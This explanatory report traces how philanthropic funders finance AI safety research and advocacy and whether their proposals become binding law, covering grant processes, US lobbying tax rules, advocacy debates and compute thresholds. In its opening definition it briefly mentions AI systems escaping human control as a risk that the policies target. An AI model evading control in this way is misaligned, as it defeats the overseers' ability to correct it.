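# How philanthropic funders shape AI safety policy, and whether their proposals become binding law

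## The funders, their money and what counts as binding law

AI safety policy covers the laws, rules and agreements meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as large cyberattacks, engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control. Much of the research behind it, and many of the people who argue for it before legislators, depend on philanthropic funders: foundations, donor advisers and wealthy individuals who give money for a public purpose. A handful of these funders supply most of the money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI companies also spend heavily on policy, but that spending serves their own business interests and is not philanthropy.

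A California bill is one example of a link between a donor and a draft law. Open Philanthropy gave money to the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the charity had registered its first federal lobbyist by October 2023. The next year its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill and often helps to draft it. The bill would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut the model down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

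Public records identify the money, the grantee and the proposed duty, but they do not show that the donors caused the bill. Giving a charity a grant is not the same as ordering it to sponsor legislation. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and carried the bill, and two other organisations co-sponsored it.

Other chains of funding stop well short of a statute. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities, a think tank, to study AI governance. Rethink Priorities later funded a new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington. In 2025 Open Philanthropy backed the institute directly, with $11.5 million over two years, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The grant is for general support, including work on standards, international governance and control of the computing power needed to train AI, and its text contains no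 reference to a specific bill.

### Where the donors came from

Most of these donors came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It developed in Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s and focused at first on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Its followers later gave more weight to humanity's long-term future and to disasters that might cut it short.

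Moskovitz and Tuna set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to look for neglected causes. That project became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna judges a cause by how many people the problem affects, how many others already work on it, and whether philanthropy can make progress. The risks of advanced AI did well on the second criterion in 2015 because almost nobody was funding work on them. The couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute around then and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and the couple have since moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle.

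For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund that February and promised well over $100 million in grants within months. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Police arrested Bankman-Fried on fraud charges in December, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud. Grantees lost money they had planned around, and the bankruptcy estate tried to recover grants that some had already received. The collapse also damaged effective altruism's reputation. Matsakis describes how Daniel Colson, who had once co-directed a project to start effective altruism groups at every college, distanced himself from the movement while building an AI policy organisation in Washington. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

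### The main funders and what they give

FTX's collapse made the field even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in late 2025, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to a survey of AI donors in Observer. They make almost all of their donations on Coefficient's recommendation.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that by September 2026 it was on course for more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The organisation had not foreseen this increase; in March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

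It is hard to tell how much of this money pays for policy, because Coefficient gives no separate figure for it. Coefficient says the totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and founding organisations. Technical safety research took $157 million in 2025. If the $351 million includes that sum, as the wording suggests, $194 million was left for security, fieldbuilding and any policy grants counted with them. The largest recent commitments are also for research: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation working on how to align AI systems with human interests; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. The money behind legislation may therefore not have tripled along with the total. Coefficient does intend to do more on policy,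 and has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors on where to give, but also runs its own funds. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, one of these funds raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Unlike Coefficient's headline totals, these figures are for a fund whose stated purpose includes advocacy to shape the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Longview's 2026 job advertisement, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, lists American AI policy as a main priority and describes a role that includes finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist.

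Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its recent rounds have concentrated on making AI go well, including through policy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Tallinn has published the legal measures he wants, which include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The fund's participants, rather than Tallinn alone, choose the grantees, using a method described in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* by the blogger thezvi, who has taken part four times. Each participant draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good a further dollar would do there. Participants then take turns giving to the applicant for whom their own curves show the next dollar would do the most good. A new platform, Lightcone Commons, opened the same method to other donors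 in 2026, with about $20 million expected in its first round.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that both campaigns and makes grants, owes its size to a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, which FLI valued at about $665 million. The price of such tokens swings wildly, so that figure is only a paper valuation. The gift was still large enough for FLI to campaign in its own name for years without asking a larger grantmaker first.

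Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy created in 2024, funds university research on AI safety. It also has a broader programme on useful applications of AI.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, but it controls the company OpenAI, a business that AI law would regulate, so its money does not belong in a total for independent donors. Its wealth is a 26 percent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation granted $7.6 million in 2024, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. An earlier promise of $25 billion has no time frame. Much of the money will go to health research, jobs and children's mental health. The part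 closest to safety is a programme on "AI resilience" under Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The table compares these sums and adds Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit with a similar outlook. Entries marked "est." are outside estimates based on public announcements. The table omits FLI because it draws on a one-time gift.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the sums cover |
|---|---|---|---|
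| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Technical safety, security, field-building; own figures |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M (est.) | Own grants and gifts it advised; the 2026 sum doubles the first half-year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M (est.) | $20M–$40M | Mostly AI, including policy |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M (est.) | about $100M | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
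| Schmidt Sciences | about $10M | about $20M (est.) | Academic safety research |
| OpenAI Foundation (counted apart) | $40.5M, to community groups | $1B, of which perhaps $250M for AI resilience (est.) | All causes; it controls OpenAI |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70 percent of the 2025 column, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. That share is approximate, partly because the rows overlap. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of nearly $16 million to Longview in October 2024, and another to Longview for AI policy development at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, so adding up what each funder reports counts some dollars twice. The figures also depend on which grants are included. A tally of all the public grants in two of Coefficient's funds gives about $400 million for 2025 instead of $351 million. Many of the sums are commitments that grantees will spend over several years.

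Much more money may follow. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Those personal gifts will count as philanthropy once the founders make them, but the 5 percent of its shares that Anthropic has set aside for a public benefit fund is company money. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI policy as opposed to malaria or animal welfare. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. That projection was conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

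This money could also shrink quickly. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and one guessed more than 10 percent. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to the same companies, in which case the older and newer sources of money would shrink together.

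### Donors who start from present harms

Another group of foundations focuses on how AI already affects workers, schools, elections and civil rights. Funders have taken this approach for about as long as the other. In 2017 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into a fund for research on bias and accountability in AI, alongside eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations.

Its largest current vehicle is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. In 2025 the coalition pledged $500 million over five years. Almeida (2026), writing on a grant-search company's blog, says the coalition believes that civil society, and not only Silicon Valley, should decide how AI changes American life. *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the coalition announced the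 first roughly $18 million in May 2026. Spread evenly, the full pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

The two groups of donors look for different grantees and tend to favour different laws. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* advises applicants to frame their work around democracy, education, the humanities, labour or security, and to take technical safety proposals elsewhere. Safety donors mostly back duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, often defined by a compute threshold such as the 10^26 calculations in the California bill. Donors concerned with present harms care more about the employer, landlord or police force that uses an AI system, whatever the system's size. Matsakis sided partly with them, arguing that lawmakers also need to hear from people outside the circle that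 worries about AI displacing humanity. One bill can include both agendas, but they compete for hearings and legislators' time, and on current figures safety donors have far more to spend.

### Legal forms and the steps to binding law

Under American law, how a donor's money can be used depends on the type of organisation that receives it. A 501(c)(3) charity is tax-exempt and may lobby within limits, but may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) non-profit may lobby without a cap and do some election work, and need not disclose its donors publicly. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, independently of candidates, but must disclose its donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that one super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million, largely from AI investors and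 OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

Organisations often come in pairs, such as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, so that the charity can do research while its sister group lobbies. The table therefore shows political spending incompletely, because money for a 501(c)(4) group may never appear in a public grants list.

Binding law here means a rule in a statute, regulation or treaty in force that creates a legal duty. Voluntary pledges do not count. In July 2023, for example, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but no statute required them to keep the promise.

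An executive order has more force, but it relies on powers Congress has granted, and the next president can withdraw it. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a Korean War-era defence production law to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

A statute lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the earlier bill. Many statutes also need an agency to write detailed implementing rules. In 2025, California's privacy regulator used a general privacy statute to write rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

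Someone then has to enforce the duty. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general followed a template from an earlier consumer-protection case against Meta. Prosecutors can act against an AI company without an AI-specific law, which makes it harder to credit enforcement to the donors who paid for AI bills.

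International rules develop in a similar way. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but it contains no commitments a court could apply. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It binds only the states that ratify it, and they may still need to pass domestic legislation before it changes what a company must do.

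## How grants decide which policies get worked on

Somebody has to work out a law in detail before a legislature can pass it, and that takes months of paid time. Grantmakers influence policy at this early stage by choosing whose time to pay for. This agenda-setting affects which problems and proposals officials consider, but officials still make the decision. Coefficient Giving's open call for AI governance proposals, which closed on 25 January 2026, is a detailed public record of how the largest funder made such choices.

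### A grant from start to renewal

Coefficient starts by choosing causes, and Tuna's criteria favoured AI risk in 2015. Coefficient also drops causes. In February 2026 it announced, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Applications under that call had closed less than three weeks earlier. Staff kept reviewing the proposals but expected to fund fewer projects than originally announced. A good application can therefore fail because the funder is leaving the field.

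Once it has settled on a cause, a funder may publish a request for proposals, which describes the work it wants and invites applications. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance listed six subjects:

- **Technical AI governance:** tools that make rules workable, such as model evaluations, security standards and ways to monitor computing power.
- **Policy development:** government policies in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out.
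- **Frontier company policy:** practices that developers could adopt voluntarily or that a law could require, such as incident reporting and outside audits.
- **International AI governance:** routes to agreements among many states, and better cooperation between the most important ones.
- **Law:** questions of liability and antitrust, and the drafting of sound legal texts.
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and how soon.

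Coefficient would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects, but only if they helped reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Even an excellent study of biased hiring software would not normally have qualified. Some items on the list are now in statutes. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires incident reports. But the European Union had already included incident reporting in its AI law in 2024, so the overlap does not show that Coefficient's money produced the Californian rule.

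Applicants first sent Coefficient a short expression of interest, on which it advised them to spend no more than an hour. Coefficient aimed to reply within three weeks, usually without feedback. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. A staff member then investigated the grant and worked out a budget with them. Staff looked for a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, a good track record and sound judgement, and later considered cost and what might go wrong. Knowing Coefficient's general outlook helped, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. More than 20 other philanthropists had also asked to hear about grants Coefficient recommended, so one favourable review could bring an applicant to several donors' attention.

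By October 2024 the applications had overwhelmed the staff. Coefficient kept the call open but raised its standards, and warned that it would reject some proposals it would previously have advanced.

A project grant pays for defined work, while general support is money an organisation can spend as it sees fit. Coefficient Giving applied a higher standard to requests for general support and expected an organisation's plans to resemble its past successes. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and Coefficient would then consider renewing it, perhaps at a larger scale. Earlier grantees could skip the public form and go straight to the person who had handled their last grant. These are sensible precautions for a funder with too many applications, but they favour organisations it already knows.

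Coefficient closed the call because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves. It expects to open others but has not decided when. Until it opens another, the choice of subjects will depend more on what its staff think is missing and less on what outsiders propose.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's alternative

Because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators take turns giving out money, an applicant can succeed with one enthusiastic evaluator, even if the others are lukewarm. Someone applying to Coefficient depends more on the investigator who handles the grant. The fund's grants are also smaller. They averaged about $390,000 in 2025, compared with roughly $1.8 million for Coefficient's public AI grants, according to outside tallies.

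Tallinn, the fund's main donor, is more specific than Coefficient about the laws he would like. His published priorities include off-switches, liability laws that would make developers pay for harm their systems cause, labelling requirements, and committees with the power to veto AI projects. The list also covers constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare. Coefficient's six subjects are mostly kinds of work, so a researcher could take its money and conclude that a liability law was a bad idea. Applicants can see from Tallinn's list what outcome he hopes for, although the evaluators are free to support something else.

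The fund has been more willing than Coefficient to support lobbying. By 2025 it had funded several 501(c)(4) groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode. Coefficient's public grants at that time included only one significant contribution to such a group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington. Either funder may have made other, unpublished grants.

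### What a foundation can pay for

US tax law gives private foundations a reason to prefer research to lobbying. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company, whereas a public charity draws on wider support. According to the Internal Revenue Service, a private foundation that spends money on lobbying or election campaigns owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount, and another 100 percent if it fails to correct the mistake in time. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe tax personally.

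A foundation may give money to a public charity that lobbies. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* describes a charity that tells a foundation it tries to influence state mental health laws. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying, because the foundation did not earmark the money for lobbying.

Project grants are more restrictive. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may support a project that includes lobbying if it does not earmark the grant for lobbying and gives no more than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a think tank plans a $500,000 project on AI audits, including $100,000 to lobby for an audit bill, a foundation could give up to $400,000, and the think tank would have to raise the rest elsewhere.

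Many foundations restrict lobbying more than the law requires. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) describes how funders often forbid grantees to lobby with project money, which protects the foundation but makes the grantee's work harder. *Private and Public Foundations May Fund Charities that Lobby* (2018), a guide from the alliance's training programme, Bolder Advocacy, calls such bans unnecessarily restrictive. The alliance advises charities on how to lobby legally and wants them to lobby more, but the IRS rules support its reading of the law.

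Coefficient's higher standard for general support matters for the same reason. General support is the simplest way for foundation money to reach a charity's lobbyists, and applicants found it the hardest kind of grant to get.

Foundations can pay for policy research much more freely than for lobbying, because the IRS does not treat "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" as lobbying. The research may recommend a law, but it has to set out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion, and the foundation cannot distribute it only to people on one side of the issue. In one IRS example, a project collects evidence of the dangers of pesticides and supports bills to ban them. It does not qualify because it doesn't give a fair account of the other side. Another project concludes that lawmakers should regulate pesticides promptly, and it qualifies because it sets out the advantages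 and disadvantages of using pesticides, of banning them and of the alternatives.

A foundation could therefore pay for a report that recommends mandatory audits of AI models, as long as it gave a fair account of the costs. But if the foundation timed the release of part of a series of reports to influence a particular bill, the cost of that part would be taxable.

### How much a charity can lobby

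Public charities also have limits. They can choose to have the IRS measure their lobbying by a formula in section 501(h) of the tax code. A charity that does not choose the formula must follow a vaguer rule that lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. The formula in IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets a limit that rises with the charity's spending, but at a falling rate. For a charity that spends $4 million a year on its charitable purposes, it works as follows:

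| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2.5 million | 5% | $125,000 |
| **Total: $4 million** | **8.75% overall** | **$350,000** |

The charity may spend no more than a quarter of this allowance, or $87,500, on appeals to the public, under the regulation in IRS's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (2013). It can spend the whole $350,000 on lobbying legislators directly.

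If the charity spent $450,000 on lobbying, it would exceed the limit by $100,000 and owe a quarter of that, $25,000, in tax. It would lose its tax exemption if its lobbying averaged more than 150 percent of the limit over four years, here $525,000 a year. The limit stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spends $40 million can therefore use only 2.5 percent of its budget for lobbying. Splitting into several charities under common control does not raise the limit, because the IRS counts them together.

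These limits leave room for a good deal of political work because the definition of lobbying is narrow. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a message to a legislator counts as direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation, including a proposal not yet introduced, and expresses a view on it. An appeal to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a legislator's phone number. A charity can therefore teach congressional staff how AI models might help someone make a biological weapon without using any of its lobbying allowance. It can also answer a committee's written request for technical advice. But if its staff urge a legislator to vote for a particular AI bill, the cost normally counts as lobbying.

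The definition of lobbying covers legislation, so efforts to influence how an agency writes a regulation generally fall outside it. Charities therefore have more freedom to influence the detailed rules under a statute than to get the statute passed. Groups that want to lobby without a cap can set up as 501(c)(4) organisations, but their donors cannot deduct the gifts from taxable income, and many foundations and donor-advised funds will not support them. A wealthy individual who does not need the deduction can avoid most of these difficulties by giving personally.

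### Research against advocacy

Tax law does not explain every choice funders make, and some advocates think funders favour research far more than the law requires. The argument became public in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money. This 501(c)(4) group, separate from the Center for AI Safety, lobbied Congress for strict rules on the most advanced models. Under its plan, developers would have had to hire private auditors, and a small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a model's release. The group's draft bill also covered liability, data centre security and emergency powers.

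The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations that year, warning that it would have to close within 30 days. He argued that only Congress both has the power to override multibillion-dollar companies and makes decisions that are likely to last. Yet many congressional staff had never heard the case that AI could cause a catastrophe. In his view, policy ideas reach them only if somebody brings the ideas to their offices, answers questions and supplies a text they can use. He estimated that AI governance employed about three researchers for every advocate.

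One of Green-Lowe's examples was the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to provide $5 million for developing checks on people who buy synthetic DNA. Such checks could make it harder for a terrorist to order the ingredients of a biological weapon designed with AI. Green-Lowe considered the bill important and fairly uncontroversial, but his group was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. He feared that legislators would take the lack of endorsements as a sign that experts did not care.

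The group's results are hard to judge. It never had more than ten full-time employees, but held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Green-Lowe also reported that three congressional offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills. He did not name the offices because that would have broken Washington's conventions, so outsiders cannot check how much the changes mattered. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

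Funding estimates roughly support his complaint. A former employee of the group estimated from public grant lists in 2025 that less than 2 percent of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. Allowing for private gifts, the former employee estimated that the true share was probably between 1 and 15 percent. Funders are especially likely to keep lobbying grants private.

Grantmakers mostly told Green-Lowe that they had better uses for the money. At least one major donor tried to estimate how much good the group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing, a test that puts ambitious bills at a disadvantage in their early stages. Some grantmakers worried that poor lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, whereas a poor research project usually wastes only money. Others thought that legislators had limited time for the subject and that a weaker group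 might use up meetings that a stronger one needed. Press stories linking AI safety groups to their donors may also have made some funders nervous.

People who knew the funding field also blamed the group itself. It had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise, and two of its founding team left early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported it more than once, so its closure is weak evidence that funders in general are biased against advocacy.

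Coefficient's call for proposals is better evidence that funding favoured research. It invited research projects, training programmes and general support, and its examples of "other projects" included conferences, websites and an incident database but no lobbying campaign. The call was only one of the ways Coefficient gave money. Coefficient did ask for policies that officials could put into practice, but funding for people to persuade those officials was missing. When the Center for AI Policy closed, the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting a bill with such strong controls on AI companies.

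### Too few groups for the new money

In 2025 advocates complained of too little money, but in *The Flood* (2026) the policy writer Anton Leicht warned that expected gifts from employees of AI companies would soon exceed what the existing groups could use well. New donors who want to influence Washington need organisations with experienced political staff, the legal freedom to lobby and, in some cases, a reputable super PAC, and only a handful qualify. Those groups use their donations to build contacts and a track record, which then attract more donations. New donors can either hold back or give these groups more than they can safely spend, which may provoke a backlash.

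Leicht thinks this concentration also narrows the field's tactics. He sees the leading groups as committed to two bets. The first is that Congress will make better offers over time, as states pass their own AI laws and the public pays more attention. The second is on a very broad alliance, including child safety groups, trade unions and right-wing populists, that formed in 2025 to defeat a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Most of these allies would refuse to give up state laws in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models.

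In 2026 a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act offered a trade of roughly that kind, and prominent safety groups opposed it. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this biases him. He also concedes that it would probably have failed anyway and that both bets are reasonable. He objects that no well-funded safety group was ready to argue for the deal, and that politicians who might offer another now have reason to expect hostile advertisements. He wants donors to support more organisations and super PACs with different politics, so that their money goes to positions they hold instead of the nearest ones available.

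Some existing groups are trying to reach a wider range of voters and politicians. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported in July that Public First Action wanted to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans. The group belongs to the same network as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the draft act, so the project widens the audience more than the range of tactics. Part of the network's money comes from Anthropic and is not philanthropy. Longview's search for people to found new organisations is closer to what Leicht proposes.

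More groups would bring back the competition for legislators' limited time that worried grantmakers in 2025. They could also weaken each other's bargaining position. If one safety group accepts the loss of state laws and another refuses, a legislator can cite the first group's support and ignore the second. Leicht responds that even donors who agree with the present strategy should want some protection in case it fails. The value of that protection depends on whether Congress's offers improve with time.

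## Policy research and staff placed in government

Donors' money mostly reaches officials as free help. A think tank may send a senator's office a detailed proposal, or a charity may pay a technical specialist to work there for a year. Political scientists have explained how this kind of help can affect what governments do, even though it doesn't involve buying votes and officials can ignore the advice.

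### Free help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this habit by the limits on legislators' staff time. Legislators care about several issues, but their staff don't have enough hours to make progress on all of them. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and can give the office research, news of what other legislators are planning, and labour such as speech-writing. This "legislative subsidy" doesn't change the legislator's goals, but it lets her do more about one of them.

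Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A think tank then does 10 hours of AI research for it for free. In the simplest version of the model, the office divides the new total of 110 hours in the same proportions as before. Work on AI rises only from 20 hours to 22, because staff move 8 of their own hours to other issues. In an office that already spent 60 hours on AI, the same help would raise the total to 66. The think tank gets three times as much extra work on AI from the more committed office, so it has good reason to help its strongest allies first.

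Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the office usually has to contribute some effort of its own. If a lobbyist suggests a promising amendment, someone on the staff must drop other work to develop it. AI policy then gets more work than it would if the help required nothing from the office, and an issue the legislator ranks lower may get less.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig thinks this shift of attention corrupts politics even without bribes, according to a Matt Yglesias passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Only some causes can fund such help, so legislators drift towards the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests also support. Critics of AI safety donors make much the same complaint when they say that catastrophic risk is crowding out work on biased or invasive AI systems.

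The subsidy model also explains why think tanks get access without giving money to candidates. Election donations are a poor explanation for much of what lobbyists achieve. One study that Hall and Deardorff discuss estimated that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Congressional offices regularly seek out research groups that have no campaign fund and few members. These groups can be more useful than companies to a like-minded legislator because the press and other politicians trust their research more readily.

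Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes change legislators' minds, for instance by telling them what their voters want. Donor-funded AI groups have also tried this. Matsakis reported that Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute, whose first donors were anonymous, published opinion polls and had met two dozen lawmakers by October 2023.

### Experts who share a view of the problem

Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not yet have a goal for others to support. Haas (1992) argued in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on international policy that they then turn to networks of experts, which he called epistemic communities. Members may come from different professions, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They can tell officials what is at stake and which policies might work. If they take jobs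 in government agencies, their influence can outlast any single piece of advice.

Haas and his colleagues studied subjects such as nuclear arms control and damage to the ozone layer. They also found limits to experts' influence. In a study of economic planning after the Second World War, John Ikenberry concluded that agreement among experts mattered only on questions outside the main political fights, and that politicians and powerful states decided the rest.

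Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, applied the idea to AI safety in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They asked how the field builds and maintains itself, and examined four sets of practices:

- online forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers
- forecasts of AI progress
- safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that these practices reinforce one another and link the members' moral convictions to their claims about AI. Someone might encounter the ideas in a student group, find a job through the community's career advice, then read and write for its forums. Members carry this shared outlook with them as they move into companies, universities and policy organisations. The researchers also considered money a factor, because grants from the FTX Future Fund had strengthened many of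 the organisations involved.

The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's introduction, which argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed and her colleagues did not study the rival community of AI ethics researchers in similar depth, so they cannot show that the AI safety community is unusually closed. They also did not trace any particular law to the safety community.

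People closer to the field have similar worries, including at Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who publish on their own forums because even the fastest academic conferences take about three months. This speeds up their work, but fewer outsiders check it, and a small circle of funders and friends can mistake its own consensus for the truth.

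Transformer also cites Paul Christiano as an example of the move into government that Haas described. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where the model-testing group METR began, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The compute threshold

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of an idea that moved from this research community into law. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the number of operations, or calculations, used in training with a simple formula:

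**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the model should change.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. A model of this size would reach the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion.

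Regulators care about what a model can do, which is hard to predict before training. Compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it in advance, but it is a rough guide to capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and designs can make a model more capable without extra compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

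*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was the proposal closest to the later American rule. The paper, which had 24 authors, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on their work, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. It suggested identifying these models by the very large amount of compute used to train them, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. It cautioned that its definition was not precise enough for regulation and should eventually take account of more than compute.

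Two of the authors, Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist, were affiliated with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that had received several Open Philanthropy grants. The paper also thanks two senior Open Philanthropy staff, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, for feedback or other input. But three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and another contributor was at Microsoft. The proposal therefore came from AI companies as well as the donors' network, and either could have brought it into government.

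President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the 10^26 reporting rule, on 30 October 2023, less than four months after the paper appeared. Developers had to notify the government and report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department could replace both provisional thresholds. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but it had not completed the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

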